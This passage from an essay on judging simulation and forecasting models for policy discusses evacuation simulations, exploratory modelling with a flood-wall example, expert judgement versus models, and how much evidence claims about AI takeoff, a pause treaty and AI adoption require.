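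After that, the team was willing to consider emergencies. The researchers simulated a severe weather warning and measured how long 80 per cent of the crowd took to leave. Opening an unused exit in the north-west corner cut the time by 23 per cent, while moving the volunteers made little difference. The university began a formal study of whether it could open the exit. The team also changed its training and its procedures for different kinds of emergency.

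Li and colleagues call this process a "trust bootstrap". People first check a simulation against something familiar, then trust it on something they can't check. This is more careful than trusting a simulation because its agents sound realistic, but there is little evidence for the emergency results. Frightened people may behave differently from people going to lunch, and nobody has compared the simulation with a real evacuation. Li and colleagues also didn't test whether the new procedures make anyone safer.

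The third version shows the risk of relying on experts' approval. The team knew the ceremony well, but they trusted a simulation that left out more than half of the crowd and used it to train volunteers. Watching the real event exposed the omission more effectively than the team's review had.

The university could test part of its most important result without waiting for an emergency. It could open the extra exit after an ordinary ceremony and time the crowd to see whether this relieves congestion as the simulation predicts. If it didn't, the university would have good reason to doubt the prediction for a storm. Success would support that prediction only partially, since the test would provide little evidence about the effects of fear.

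### The case against strict tests

Zeng, Voinov and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic World Analysis (AWA)* that developing and testing a good model may take years, and that the world changes in the meantime. A government that waited for a fully tested model of AI takeoff might not have one until the takeoff was over.

When a decision is urgent, the bank regulators sometimes let a bank use a model before it has finished validating it. The bank should then pay more attention to the model's limitations, tell the people who rely on it, and consider limiting its use. Governments could treat an untested forecast the same way, for example by using it to decide what to monitor before using it to decide what to ban.

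People who reject a model must rely on something else, usually expert judgement. Zeng and colleagues point out that methods for collecting expert judgement vary and often leave no clear record for assessing its quality. An official's hunch about how fast firms will adopt AI is also a forecast, and usually nobody scores it. It would be inconsistent to demand a long record of success from the model but none from the official. The fair comparison is between the model and the best alternative for the same task, just as forecasters already compare models with a baseline.

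As an alternative, Zeng and colleagues propose a panel of AI agents that play experts, search for evidence and write scenarios. When they tried it on nitrogen pollution in the Netherlands, the panel produced two possible paths from 2026 to 2041. Users can trace the evidence and assumptions behind each path, which would help a reviewer find mistakes but doesn't make the conclusions correct. The evaluation covered qualities such as logical coherence, which a false scenario can also have.

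Strict tests also favour models of familiar events. The emergency team wanted something it could check, so it turned from online rumours to an annual ceremony. Li and colleagues recognise the paradox, since simulations are most valuable for events that are hard to observe. They expect the same difficulty in long-term climate planning and national security. If governments applied one strict standard to every AI forecast, they would accept some models of how firms adopt AI and reject every model of takeoff, even if takeoff posed the greater danger.

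This objection is strong against a rule that simply accepts or rejects models, but weaker against a rule about what officials may claim from a model. A government can prepare for a fast takeoff because it is possible, without claiming to know when it will happen. If an event is rare, that is a reason to accept a more modest claim about it, but not to accept weak evidence for an ambitious one.

### Comparing policies across many models

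Exploratory modelling takes this idea further. Chen (2026, not the Chen who modelled job losses), in *Human-Simulation Interaction*, restates Steve Bankes's 1993 distinction between consolidative and exploratory modelling. In consolidative modelling, people combine what they know into one model and use it as a stand-in for the target. In exploratory modelling, they accept that many models are plausible and use a computer to find out how the conclusions change from one model to another. They can then look for a policy that works reasonably well in all of them, or find the conditions under which a policy fails.

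For example, the three versions of the river model fit past flows equally well but disagree about what will happen if developers pave the valley. Suppose the council can build a flood wall for £2 million, £4 million or £7 million, and a flood would do £10 million of damage. The table gives the total cost, in millions of pounds, if the same storm comes once.

| Wall holds back | 100 mm of rain (75 mm flow) | 80 mm of rain (60 mm flow) | 64 mm of rain (48 mm flow) |
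|---|---|---|---|
| 50 mm | 12 | 12 | 2 |
| 60 mm | 14 | 4 | 4 |
| 75 mm | 7 | 7 | 7 |

A council that wants to limit the worst possible cost should build the highest wall. It can make this decision without knowing which version is right.

But the council still needs to decide which versions to include. A fourth version might assume that 125 mm of rain fell and 32 per cent of it ran off, which also gives the observed flow of 40 mm. After the paving, it predicts about 94 mm, which would flood the town whichever wall the council built. With this version included, the worst costs become £12 million, £14 million and £17 million, so the same rule now selects the lowest wall instead.

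A rain gauge could settle this. If it recorded 80 mm and could be wrong by up to a quarter, the true figure was between 60 and 100 mm, which rules out the fourth version but none of the original three. Exploratory modellers therefore don't need to prove that any one model is right, but they need evidence for including or excluding each one. An absurd model can determine the policy if their test is too lenient, and they may exclude the model that turns out to be true if it is too strict.

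They also need to check the assumptions that all the models share. Every version above assumes that 75 per cent of the rain will run off once the valley is paved. If the true share is 90 per cent and 100 mm of rain falls, the flow will be 90 mm and even the highest wall will fail. Comparing the versions cannot reveal this mistake, because they all use the same figure.

Officials also can't treat the share of models that predict an outcome as the probability of that outcome. If nine models out of ten predict a slow takeoff, that doesn't make a slow takeoff 90 per cent likely, because the modeller might have built nine variations on one idea.

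Chen thinks simulations with language models discourage exploration because people tend to judge whether one fluent answer to their question sounds right instead of comparing many answers. Language models also favour likely responses, which makes unusual scenarios rarer. Running the same language model a hundred times is therefore a poor substitute for running a hundred different models.

Chen would base trust in an exploratory simulation partly on whether it raises possibilities its users hadn't considered. That is a reasonable test of a tool for generating ideas. But Chen acknowledges that exploration can create false confidence, and a surprising result may come from a faulty program. Anyone who wants to base a policy on such a result should first look for evidence that it could happen in the real system.

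### Matching the evidence to the claim

A model can support one claim but not another, so it makes sense to set the standard separately for each claim. The table does this using the earlier results.

| Claim | Main evidence to ask for | Is evidence about the mechanism needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Short-range forecast | Skill against a good simple baseline on new data, under conditions like those ahead | Usually not, though it can warn that conditions are about to change |
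| Long-range forecast | Backtests over equally long periods, and similar forecasts from rival models that fit the record | Yes, for anything likely to change before the forecast date |
| Effect of a policy | Correct predictions for similar past policies, or a trial | Yes, for the parts the policy will affect, and more of it if the policy is unlike earlier ones |
| Range of possibilities | Tests that rule out some models, and a serious search for others | Enough to show that each possibility is plausible |
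| Explanation | Tests on which rival explanations disagree, and evidence about the parts | Yes, since the mechanism is what the claim is about |

The FDA's two scales can then guide how much evidence to demand for each kind of claim. A town that uses a forecast to schedule a meeting needs much less evidence than a country that uses one to plan its defences.

The claim that AI will surpass human scientists in every field within 18 months of automating coding is a long-range forecast. It cannot be backtested because no takeoff has happened, and models that fit the record so far make different predictions about what comes next. According to Gan, the medians in the AI Futures Project's own published forecasts for this period range from 9 to 18 months, and the 90th percentiles range from 3.6 to 15.5 years.

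The claim therefore fails as a forecast, but an 18-month takeoff remains one of several possibilities that the evidence doesn't rule out. That might justify training inspectors to count AI chips, since the inspectors would be useful in many scenarios and a mistake would cost little more than their salaries. It would not justify a treaty that worked only if the takeoff lasted 18 months.

The claim that a pause could hold until month 18.9 needs even more support, because it is about the effect of a policy. Governments would need evidence about the cost of monitoring and how quickly a rival could catch up. They could collect some of it before signing anything, for example by running trial inspections of a few data centres. They could also avoid relying on a fixed date. Gan suggests a standard of detection that becomes stricter over time, or an earlier restart. A treaty could go further and tie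 its review dates to how much computing power inspectors find.

A claim about the diffusion of AI can be much better supported. About a quarter of US firms use AI, according to the Census survey, and if that share keeps growing as it has over the past year, it will reach about 30 per cent by the spring of 2027. This short-range forecast has an obvious baseline, the firms' own expectations for the next six months. If a forecaster beat that baseline several times while the question stayed the same, that record would be good evidence for the next forecast. A software company could use that forecast to plan how many customer support staff to hire, without knowing why firms adopt AI.

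If a minister uses the same curve to argue that a subsidy will speed up adoption, the curve's forecasting record is hardly relevant, because the claim is about the effect of a policy. The government would need evidence of that effect, such as a trial in randomly chosen towns, before paying for the subsidy nationwide.
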